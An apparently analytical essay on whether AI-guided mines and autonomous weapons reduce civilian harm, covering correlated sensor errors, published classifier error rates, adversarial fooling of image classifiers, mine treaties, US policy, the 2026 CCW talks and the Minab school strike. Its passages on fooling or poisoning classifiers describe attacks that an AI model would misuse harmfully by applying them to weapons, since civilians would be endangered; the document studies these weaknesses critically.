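Requiring several sensors to agree, as Sauer's mine does, can produce a very low error rate from mediocre sensors only if they rarely make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of two sensors mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks, and that the mine fires only if both detect a tank. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 1 in 10,000 civilian vehicles (1% of 1%). But if the second sensor errs in 20% of the cases where the first one does, both will be wrong about 20 in 10,000, twice as many as the single classifier in the earlier example.

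Gottschalk and his colleagues calculate that when each sensor has a small error rate p, both fail together at a rate of about ρp + p², where ρ is the correlation between their errors (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always occur together). A correlation of about 0.19 is enough to produce the 20 civilian triggers. When they trained pairs of neural networks to recognize handwritten letters and small photographs, they measured correlations of 0.57 to 0.74. Giving the two networks different designs barely changed the correlation. Training them on separate data lowered it, but only from about 0.71 to 0.58 for the letters and from about 0.74 to 0.65 for the photographs. With correlations like those, the two-sensor mine would fire at roughly 60 to 75 of the 10,000 civilian vehicles, compared with 100 for a single sensor.

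Those networks were looking at the same pictures, so different kinds of sensor should do better. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that some pairs, such as radar and cameras, have completely uncorrelated errors, because radar works well in bad weather but irrelevant metal objects can confuse it, while cameras have trouble with bad weather but not with those objects. This seems right for errors caused by the surroundings. Fog, for instance, would not affect the weight on Sauer's cable.

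A vehicle's own features can also cause errors, and different sensors may well make these errors together. A bulldozer is heavy and loud, has a hot diesel engine and runs on tracks. It could come close to passing the weight, heat and sound tests for a tank all at once, leaving only the camera to prevent an attack on its driver. Luckey's pair is fairly easy to tell apart, because a school bus, though heavy and often diesel-powered, has no tracks or turret and its outline is nothing like a tank's.

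Requiring sensors to agree also makes the weapon miss more tanks. If each sensor recognizes 95% of tanks and their misses are independent, two sensors will both recognize about 18 of 20 tanks, and four sensors will all recognize about 16. Requiring agreement doesn't make testing much easier either. If testers knew that the sensors' errors were independent, they could check each sensor separately against a looser standard, but Gottschalk and his co-authors calculate that proving independence would take about as many trials as testing the whole system directly.

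### Error rates in published tests

Public studies from 2025 and 2026 apparently don't report how often a roadside sensor mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank, though they give many other figures.

The best evidence for Luckey comes from civilian traffic. *UAV-Based Intelligent Traffic Surveillance System* (2025) describes software that classified vehicles filmed by a drone 200 meters up. It scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on buses, depending on the measure, compared with 90.3% accuracy overall, because buses have a distinctive shape and size. The traffic included no tanks, so the study didn't test whether the software could tell a bus from a tank.

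Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organization, tested software on photographs of 18 types of military vehicle, including the T-72, the Leopard 2 and a military truck (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025, *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*). They used models that match pictures to words, so the models can name a vehicle without special training. The best of these got 88.5% right on clear images. Since every vehicle in the test was military, a typical error might be calling a T-72 a T-90, and the test did not measure how often the models would mistake a school bus for a tank.

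Results were less consistent on footage from a real war. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested a model from the same family on 289 pictures of military vehicles cut from three public videos from Ukraine. The model only had to name the general kind of vehicle, such as an armored personnel carrier or a truck. It was right 81% of the time on one video, 88% on another and 45% on the third, and the researchers attributed the difference to video quality.

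*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested the detection step by running detectors trained on civilian pictures on 3,316 frames of new footage from military sites in France and Norway, where snow, rain and trees partly hid the vehicles. The best detector had an average precision of 29.3%, a measure that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. A badly placed box counts as a failure, and some boxes failed only because they left out a tank's gun barrel, so the score doesn't mean that the detector was wrong 71% of the time. The researchers concluded that training on military footage is still crucial.

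The researchers had to merge tanks, cars and vans into a single class, "vehicle," to use civilian training data. They acknowledge that a human operator would still have to judge whether the vehicle was a threat. The test therefore did not cover the distinction in Luckey's example, between a school bus and a tank.

The highest scores come from overhead radar. The standard test, MSTAR, is a set of 1990s radar images of military vehicles, such as the T-72 tank, and a bulldozer. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026) reports 98% accuracy from a model that handles both images and text. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) reports 99.1% from a different network. Shaya then blanked out the vehicle in every picture and retrained the network, which still named the right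 vehicle 73.3% of the time from the ground around it, compared with 10% for guessing. Ramirez and colleagues warn that their own result may have been skewed because their images came from two sites, with different vehicles at each.

Shaya also used a newer set of radar images showing 40 civilian vehicle types, including buses. The network's accuracy was 96.8% in the kinds of scene it had trained on and 22.8% in new ones. Hiding the background in both training and testing raised accuracy in new scenes to 30.8%, so the background had been causing errors there.

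Identifying 40 models from above is much harder than telling a bus from a tank at the roadside, so a mine should do better than 22.8%. But the same thing could go wrong in any classifier that learns from examples. If most of the training pictures show tanks in muddy fields and buses in city streets, a network can score well by recognizing fields and streets. Buses on muddy country roads, where armies are likely to lay mines, would then be most at risk.

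Military systems trained on large secret collections may be much better than any of these, but outsiders can't check. Peter Asaro, a spokesman for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, raised this problem about Anduril's products in a CNN Business article excerpted in Stanford CIS's *Palmer Luckey's second act*. "What are the error rates for misidentifying things?" he asked, adding that you don't really know unless you can test the system. Luckey has offered to bet his life on every detection of a Chinese destroyer, but that doesn't give an error rate, and Anduril doesn't seem to have published one.

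### What makes recognition worse

A mine has to work in any weather. The TNO team covered parts of their photographs with gray marks that imitated rain, snow or a row of obstacles. With about 80% of the picture covered, a model that had scored 81% on the uncovered photographs dropped 60 percentage points with the "rain" but only 22 with vertical bars, probably because the bars left whole pieces of the vehicle visible. Real rain doesn't hide 80% of a nearby tank, so the difference between the two patterns is more useful than the size of either drop.

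Van Woerden and colleagues also found that extra training could make a model look better than it was. Training only the last layer of one model on military vehicles raised its accuracy on clear photographs from 55.6% to 88%. But their figures work out to an average accuracy, over every level of "snow" from none to total, of about 30% before the training and 32% after it.

Darkness also makes errors more likely. In *Toward Unified Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification and Automatic License Plate Recognition* (2026), a study of civilian vehicles, infrared pictures taken at night made up 21.5% of the images but 39.4% of the errors about vehicle type, so an error was more than twice as likely in a night picture as in the others.

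Sensors get dirty and wear out. Unlike a car, a mine may lie in a ditch for a month without anyone cleaning its sensors. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) uses mud on a camera lens to explain why a self-driving car needs sensors that can work independently. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Possenti, Cianca and colleagues also list aging parts, software errors and sensors drifting out of alignment as causes of faults. They note that combining several sensors can mask a fault without revealing which sensor has it.

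Camouflage mainly makes a weapon miss tanks. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes camouflaged vehicles that look small and blend into their surroundings. Its method combines infrared, which shows differences in heat, with sensors that detect how surfaces reflect light and what they are made of, because a disguise that works against one sensor may fail against another. Camouflage can also endanger buses indirectly, because an army whose mines keep missing hidden tanks will be tempted to lower the confidence threshold, and more civilian vehicles will then score above it.

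Unfamiliar vehicles are more directly dangerous, because an ordinary classifier has to choose among the classes it knows. Shaya trained a radar network on 40 vehicle types but left out some of them at one viewing angle, 45 degrees from the nearest view of them in the training data. When shown those types, the network confidently misidentified 89.5% of the images as types it had trained on at that angle. Shaya suggests passing such cases to a human analyst. A mine on its own has no analyst, so the equivalent would be to hold fire, which would let some tanks through.

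Troops also drive civilian vehicles. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) describes a set of drone test videos chosen to resemble real combat. Its military classes include unarmored "militarized cars" and general-purpose trucks. A pickup that carries soldiers may be the same model as one that carries vegetables, so better recognition of shapes won't protect civilian pickups if an army wants its mines to stop the ones carrying soldiers.

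### The school bus and the ostrich

These problems can all arise by accident, but an enemy can also try to cause errors on purpose. The best-known demonstration that this is possible involves a school bus.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues started with photographs that AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labeled correctly. They searched for the smallest change to each photograph that would make AlexNet give a label they had chosen. A person could hardly see the changes, but AlexNet labeled every altered picture in one set "ostrich." Other networks, including some trained on different data, also mislabeled many such pictures.

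The school bus mistaken for an ostrich has become a standard warning about autonomous weapons. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) points out that a person would never make that mistake, and argues that human control should therefore act as a fail-safe. A mine built to destroy tanks would presumably not fire at a bus it labeled an ostrich, but the researchers who produced the original error could choose the wrong label, and could have chosen "tank" instead.

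The 2013 experiment altered image files, but an enemy facing a mine would have to alter what the mine's sensors pick up. Amoroso and his co-authors report that this is also possible, citing a test in which changing the lighting on a real stop sign made a system read it as a speed limit sign. They also warn that somebody could corrupt the examples a weapon learns from. An enemy would usually want its tanks to pass as harmless. It might also want to get a mine to fire uselessly, or to kill civilians and so disgrace the army that laid it, which is the worry behind Sauer's minivan example.

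More than a decade later, engineers have made classifiers harder to fool, but less accurate on unaltered pictures. The usual method is to include altered pictures in the training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models hardened this way. The 30 that sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection, averaged 46.7% accuracy under attack. On unaltered pictures, they were 17.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary model, partly because that model has a stronger design. Compared with ordinary models of the same design, they were 8.5 points less accurate.

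*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) found that hardening image-recognition models against attack made them more stable but did not make them classify images as people do. The best of the four hardened models it examined got 79.7% right on unaltered pictures and 62.3% under a standard attack. The researchers then generated 1,008 images on which pairs of these models confidently disagreed, using classes such as garbage truck and military plane, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each model matched the human choice on about half the images designed to divide it from another model, which is no better than chance. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 85% of the time.

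Telling a bus from a tank is easier than choosing among 1,000 classes, so a mine might do better than these figures suggest. But they do show that the weakness behind the ostrich error still exists. Amoroso and colleagues argue that a weapon could outperform soldiers on average and still make disastrous errors that no soldier would make. That concern is reasonable, but it is a weaker objection when the alternative is a pressure plate, which goes off under every bus without an enemy having to fool it.

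### Who is on the bus?

Even a perfect classifier would identify only the vehicle, not who was inside. Luckey's bus is "full of children," but no sensor in Sauer's mine could detect a child. The mine wouldn't detonate for the bus because the bus doesn't look, sound or weigh like a T-72, so it also wouldn't detonate for a bus full of soldiers.

This matters much less with a tank. Sauer borrows the Red Cross's phrase "military objects by nature" for the targets of these mines. A tank is military no matter who is inside, so recognizing one mostly settles whether it is a target. A bus or a pickup may be civilian in the morning and carry troops in the afternoon, with no change that a camera could see. A soldier judging it would look at what the people are wearing and doing, where they came from and whether they have weapons, and might still be wrong.

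An army can avoid the problem by limiting the target profile to tanks and other vehicles that only armies use, but then enemy troops in buses, pickups and trucks can drive past its mines. If it widens the profile to stop them, the mine's false-positive rate will depend on who is using the local trucks that week, which no test of the classifier can measure in advance.

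## What does the law require of mines and autonomous weapons?

The law of war bans a few kinds of weapons and regulates how people use the rest. No treaty sets a maximum error rate for mines or any other weapon. The mine in Luckey's example is usually legal, and so far no treaty bans autonomous weapons as a class.

### Rules for every weapon

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, which states added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977. Four of its articles matter here:

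- Article 48 contains the rule of distinction. Armies must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and may direct their operations only against military objectives.
- Article 51 bans indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks with a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, and attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage.
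- Article 57 requires precautions. People who plan an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons, to avoid civilian harm or at least minimize it.
- Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

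More than 170 states, including Russia and Ukraine, are parties to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States is not, but it accepts the principle of distinction and the ban on indiscriminate attacks as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

On the usual view, a mine with a pressure plate doesn't automatically break Article 51, even though it goes off under anything heavy enough, because soldiers direct it by choosing where and when to lay it. If they lay anti-tank mines in a fenced field in front of their trenches, after the civilians have fled, they are directing them at enemy armor. If they bury the same mines under a road that a school bus uses every morning, they are very probably making an indiscriminate attack. A court would look at the people who chose to mine the road, whereas Luckey objects to the mine itself.

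Sauer takes the stricter view that anti-personnel mines with tripwires are incompatible with the principle of distinction wherever soldiers put them, because such a mine is either on or off and does not select its targets. Many governments banned them for much the same reason. Governments that have kept them, including those of the United States and Russia, don't accept that the general rules already make them illegal.

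A state would have to examine an AI mine's software during its Article 36 review. The article doesn't specify which tests to run or what error rate is acceptable, and it doesn't require the state to publish its findings. A government could therefore approve a mine that mistakes one civilian vehicle in 10,000 for a tank, and outsiders might never learn the figure. The status of these reviews is also contested. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected to draft wording in Geneva that treated them as "in addition to" states' legal obligations, because many states already have a legal duty to carry them out.

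### Must an army use its more discriminating weapon?

Luckey says that anyone who kills people in war should use the best technology available. Article 57 requires a limited version of this. Suppose a brigade wants to block a road that civilians still use, and it has plenty of both TM-62Ms and a newer mine that has spared buses in realistic tests. If both mines stop tanks equally well, the brigade's commander would struggle to justify laying the TM-62Ms.

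The CCW's Amended Protocol II, the main treaty on how armies may use mines, supports this reading. Article 3 requires all feasible precautions to protect civilians and lists circumstances that bear on what is feasible, including "the availability and feasibility of using alternatives."

The argument against a general duty rests on the word "feasible," which the same article defines as practicable or practically possible, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. A commander with 200 smart mines and 50 kilometers of front can reasonably save them for the roads near a town. After NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, some lawyers contended that an air force with guided bombs had to use them in cities. The United States doesn't accept such a general duty. The duty could also put stricter rules on armies that invest in accuracy than on those that don't, and no rule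 obliges a state to buy more accurate weapons.

Both sides can be right, because the first means a particular attack and the second a general rule. The commander with a full depot has a duty to choose the better mine, but only if it is better on that road. To show that, Luckey would need error rates that manufacturers have not published. Article 57 also covers more than the choice between two mines. The brigade could fence off the road, warn the local people, or give up the attack if it would harm too many civilians.

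### What the mine treaties ban

The Ottawa Convention bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, which it defines as mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person." It does not cover anti-vehicle mines, the type that fits Luckey's example, and nearly every army can legally own them.

Most of the world has outlawed anti-personnel mines. Sauer counted 164 countries that prohibited them in October 2024. People sometimes answer Luckey by saying that land mines are already outlawed, but this only partly answers him, because the kind of mine in his example is generally not banned. The bans do show that governments can respond to a weapon that doesn't distinguish between targets by giving it up.

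The convention conflicts more directly with Luckey's argument in a case he doesn't mention. An anti-personnel mine that could tell a soldier from a child without error would still be illegal for every party to the convention, because the presence of a person would set it off. A mine that a watching soldier fires by remote control is allowed, because the victim doesn't trigger it. The treaty therefore requires a human decision to set off an anti-personnel mine, however good the mine's software is.

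Governments disagree about where the line between anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines lies. Under Article 2 of the treaty, an anti-vehicle mine doesn't become an anti-personnel mine just because it has an anti-handling device, an extra fuze that fires when somebody tries to move the mine. Sauer describes the exemption more narrowly, writing that it covers anti-tank mines only if they have no such device. The harder cases are anti-vehicle mines that people can set off by accident, for instance by walking into a tilt rod. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch have argued that the ban covers these mines whatever their makers call them, while several parties to the convention have replied that it doesn't deal with anti-vehicle mines at all.

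Amended Protocol II, agreed in 1996, covers anti-vehicle mines. Its parties include the United States, Russia, China and Ukraine. Parties must record where their minefields are, and clear or otherwise secure them without delay once active hostilities end. If they scatter anti-vehicle mines from aircraft or artillery, the mines must, "to the extent feasible," destroy or neutralize themselves, with a backup that deactivates them. The protocol also bans mines specifically designed to go off when a deminer uses a detector. A mine whose magnetic sensor happens to react to detectors is probably still allowed.

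These rules do not require a hand-laid TM-62M to have a timer, or any mine to have a sensor that can recognize a bus. The United States and Denmark led an attempt to add stricter rules for anti-vehicle mines, mainly that deminers should be able to detect them and that mines outside fenced areas should switch themselves off. The talks ended without agreement in 2006, with Russia among the opponents.

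### The five withdrawals

In March 2025 the defense ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, and Finland soon announced that it planned to leave too. A Reuters report carried by ThePrint links the departures to Russian threats. Russia never joined the convention and still used the anti-personnel mines that its neighbors had given up.

A state's withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty takes effect six months after it notifies the United Nations. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. They may now make, stockpile and lay anti-personnel mines. But they are still parties to Amended Protocol II, which requires an anti-personnel mine either to destroy and deactivate itself within set times or to lie in a marked, fenced area that soldiers monitor.

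They had to leave while they were at peace. If a state is in an armed conflict when its six-month notice period ends, it stays bound by the convention until the conflict is over. Ukraine therefore couldn't leave this way, and in July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the convention instead. The convention has no provision for suspension, and other parties objected.

These governments wanted the freedom to use anti-personnel mines, and leaving the convention didn't commit them to using smarter ones. If Poland fences and monitors a pressure mine that cannot tell a farmer from an invading soldier, that mine is now as lawful for Poland as one with sensors.

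### American policy on mines

The United States has never joined the Ottawa Convention, and presidents have changed its policy several times. In 2004, George W. Bush decided that American forces would stop using "persistent" anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines, which don't switch themselves off, after 2010. Barack Obama limited anti-personnel mines to the defense of South Korea in 2014. Donald Trump lifted that limit in January 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in June 2022. In November 2024, however, Biden approved sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine.

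Hegseth reversed Biden's policy in a memo of 2 December 2025 and gave the Pentagon 90 days to write a new policy without geographic limits. American commanders should therefore be able to use anti-personnel mines outside Korea again. It is less clear whether the new policy keeps Bush's rule against persistent mines. That rule matters more to Luckey's example than the later changes do, because it also covers anti-vehicle mines and would stop American forces from laying anything like a TM-62M.

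### What Directive 3000.09 allows

The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, and the department last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

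That is a looser requirement than having a person approve each shot. A commander might exercise judgment by choosing the weapon, the area, the time and the kind of target, then let the weapon attack on its own. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) explains that the appropriate level of judgment varies with the weapon and the mission. A system that shoots down drones over a base may need less human input during an attack than a munition circling above a city.

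The directive also requires realistic testing and legal review. Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that commanders and operators must use the weapons with appropriate care and follow the law of war. A weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself generally needs approval from senior officials before formal development and again before soldiers receive it. Some systems are exempt, such as supervised ones that defend bases and ships from incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the approval when the military need is urgent.

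The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office worked on the 2023 update, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," according to Breaking Defense. American policy also has no rule that a robot must never decide who lives and who dies, which is the rule Luckey most often argues against.

The directive also exempts mines. A plain pressure mine meets the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon about as well as many missiles do, because it needs no further action from an operator once it is armed. The exemption could also cover a mine with a neural network. The XM204 is harder to classify, because it launches a second munition that finds the target.

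These rules may soon change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026 ordering an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The new version was due in early September, but it is not clear whether the Pentagon has issued it. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone or missile that strikes them. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put the directive's phrase about human judgment into law through its draft of the 2027 defense bill, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A later administration could not then drop the requirement by rewriting the directive.

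### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the others. Since 2021 it has proposed prohibiting two groups: weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and weapons that target people. For the rest, it proposes four kinds of limit:

1. on targets, for example by allowing attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks
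2. on how long, over how large an area and on what scale the weapon operates
3. on the situations in which armies use it, for example by keeping it away from places where civilians are present
4. on human supervision, so that a person can step in and switch the weapon off in time

Sauer's imagined AI mine would fit this scheme fairly well, because it attacks only T-72s and soldiers can disarm it by radio. It would be allowed if its makers could show that its behavior was predictable enough, though an army might have to keep it off roads that civilians were still using. A TM-62M would fail most of these tests if the treaty covered mines. According to *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC's central worry about autonomous weapons is that users probably won't know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where, and soldiers who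 bury a pressure mine don't know this either.

The ICRC's proposal leaves room for a mine that attacks only tanks, so it does not closely match the refusal of AI that Luckey criticized at TED. The ICRC would, however, reject an AI mine designed to recognize soldiers. Luckey's argument does apply to people who want to ban every autonomous weapon.

### Geneva, November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. In 2019 they agreed on guiding principles, including that the law of war applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. An expert group then worked on possible elements of an agreement. In August 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross called the group's draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a binding treaty. The group's chair told a United Nations meeting that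 it had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The group left open whether an agreement would be binding. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) considers the final report heavily watered down. Løvold's newsletter comes from Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

One disagreement was about the word "control." Many governments wanted the text to require "context-appropriate human judgment and control" over these weapons. In March the American delegation rejected "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care," according to the Lieber Institute. The United States argues that existing law already requires human judgment where it matters and that commanders remain accountable whatever technology they use. It also says that fixed standards would put its forces at a disadvantage against adversaries who don't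 observe them, which is close to Luckey's argument.

The CCW's Review Conference opened on 16 November. In October, 50 states had called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarizes Guardian reporting. The Irish-led group proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with experts delivering a draft protocol at the end. Løvold says a clear majority at the conference backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

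The main positions were more varied than "for" and "against". The table draws on three sources: Løvold; Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026), which relays reporting from Politico and NPR; and Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), another summary of the Guardian's reporting.

| Government or group | Position at the conference |
|---|---|
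| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Negotiate a binding treaty within one year |
| A clear majority of states | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| France | A "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts |
| Germany | An "international instrument," without insisting on a binding protocol |
| China and Iran | Supportive of a new protocol, or at least willing to accept one |
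| United States | Five more years of talks, on optional guidelines |
| Russia | No mandate to negotiate |

France and Germany had both joined the call for a strict mandate in October, so they either softened their position or had understood the call differently from its other supporters. The UK, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Estimates of how many states wanted negotiations vary. The ICRC counted more than 70 before the conference, while *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), which reproduces a Swissinfo report, puts the number at nearly 100, and the Guardian puts it at more than 100.

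Such a majority could not prevail because the CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. On the first day, Russia held up the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights (also reported in Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). Russia kept out observers, including the European Union, and the other delegations had to continue the talks informally.

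Løvold followed the text as it shrank. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the key terms in square brackets, which mark wording states haven't agreed on, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate." Overnight on Friday, the proposed "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements." At about 2:00 a.m. on Saturday, the screen showed a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions."

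This wording no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions." Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiation. Both phrases were gone by 3:30. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument," and a group of experts will report back in 2028.

Accounts differ on how much blame the United States deserves. Løvold writes that the United States and Russia both gradually weakened the text and got what they wanted, a process in which either can veto binding rules. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering, while the American delegates sought a statement everyone could accept. Both accounts may be accurate, since the United States could seek consensus on an agreement and still insist that it not be binding.

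Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement," according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), though she acknowledged that others might view it less favorably. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, also welcomed the result. Before the conference, Blanchard had argued in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that a binding treaty was not the only worthwhile outcome, because political declarations and shared guidance can also change how armies behave. The new mandate could still produce such declarations or guidance, but it doesn't oblige anyone to accept limits.

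Treaty supporters might now negotiate outside the CCW, as the founders of the Ottawa Convention did. Those founders were dissatisfied with what the CCW had agreed on mines in 1996 and had their own treaty by the end of 1997. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of it, and would probably stay out of a similar treaty on autonomous weapons.

### Is there a "shadow campaign"?

Gizmodo reported in October 2024 that Luckey had spoken of a "shadow campaign" at the United Nations. This claim can be tested against Russia's conduct there. If Russia were trying to trick the West into giving up AI weapons, it would probably encourage a treaty, perhaps sign it, and then secretly break it while Western armies obeyed.

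Russia has done nearly the opposite. In December 2023, ten months before Luckey spoke, the General Assembly voted 152 to 4 to ask the secretary-general to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons. The United States voted in favor and Russia voted against. In November 2026, Russia wouldn't accept even the word "negotiate." The most persistent advocates of a treaty include Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand, none of which is an American adversary.

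China fits Luckey's description somewhat better. Since 2018 it has said it favors a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, while continuing to develop military AI. But it defines the banned weapons so narrowly, for instance as ones that nobody can switch off, that few real weapons would qualify, so the ban would not disarm the West either. China has also argued for the ban openly. It abstained in the 2023 vote.

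Luckey could answer that a covert campaign wouldn't show up in votes, and that Russia might oppose rules for itself while quietly encouraging Western activists. That is possible, but he is not known to have produced evidence for it, and Russia's public conduct counts against it. If Russia wanted Western governments to bind themselves, it had little reason to obstruct talks where many of them were trying to do that.

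A more reasonable fear behind the accusation is that law-abiding countries can, without being tricked, bind themselves by a treaty that their likely enemy never joins. The Ottawa Convention put Finland, Poland and the Baltic states in that position with Russia, and they responded by withdrawing openly, with six months' notice.

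## What has happened when smarter weapons were used?

Luckey's argument depends on the factual claim that smart weapons kill fewer people by mistake than dumb ones. No army is known to have published results from using an AI mine, so the evidence has to come from other weapons, such as missiles, air defenses and drones. Some also comes from Anduril's surveillance towers, which are unarmed but have to recognize people. In each case, it matters whether the mistake began with the machine or with the people using it, because better recognition by the weapon would prevent only some mistakes.

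### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. Most of the others were teachers and parents. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

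The Pentagon has published no account of what went wrong. Journalists have pieced together a likely sequence, mostly from anonymous officials:

1. The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. By late 2016 a wall separated it from the base, and satellite pictures from 2017 show a football pitch.
2. American target data still treated the building as part of the base. Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, The New York Times (2026) reported in March.
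3. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but the note sat in a system with no connection to the main target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.
4. The Pentagon's software for preparing targets displayed warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored them for "expediency," according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.
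5. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system that runs on software from the company Palantir, recommended the site as a target. EconoTimes attributes this to Bloomberg.
6. Somebody approved the strike, and the missile flew where its planners had sent it. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision, though he was speaking as an outsider.

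If this sequence is right, the original mistake was an old database entry that people had failed to correct. Maven then passed the mistake on, and people who could have caught it didn't. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached a similar conclusion in March. His sources blamed the thousands of people who study satellite photographs and build target lists before a war begins. Their account is compatible with Bloomberg's later report, because a system that draws on a faulty list can recommend a faulty target.

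Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The software may have worked as designed, but a design can be poor if it lets a busy officer skip a warning. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that when machines do so much of the work of combining intelligence, a design flaw can easily cause "outsized problems."

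Reports that the military relied too heavily on AI are harder to assess, because they don't explain what the officers would have done without it. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials as saying that the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That pace could explain why nobody rechecked the building, but not why the entry was years out of date.

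An American official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had struck the school (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Investigators sent their findings to US Central Command in April. An official quoted by KEYT, a California television station, blamed the later delay on the need to examine failures that went back years. In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). The elections took place on 3 November, and the findings were still secret on 26 November.

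The outline of a leaked version may already be public. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) lists outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system as contributing causes. The headline makes a stronger claim, since AI is only one of these three causes.

### Could the missile have recognized a school?

A Tomahawk missile can already recognize its surroundings in a limited way, by comparing pictures of the ground below with stored ones to correct its course. This helps it find the right place, but doesn't reveal what people use the place for.

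Luckey wants weapons to recognize the target itself. In Minab, a missile with a classifier trained to recognize schools would have had some clues, including the football pitch, pink and blue walls, and perhaps children in the yard. A Tomahawk flies at roughly 240 meters a second, so if its camera could make out the yard from two kilometers away, the software would have had about eight seconds to call off the attack. Onboard recognition might therefore have saved the school, but the Tomahawk is not known to have this feature.

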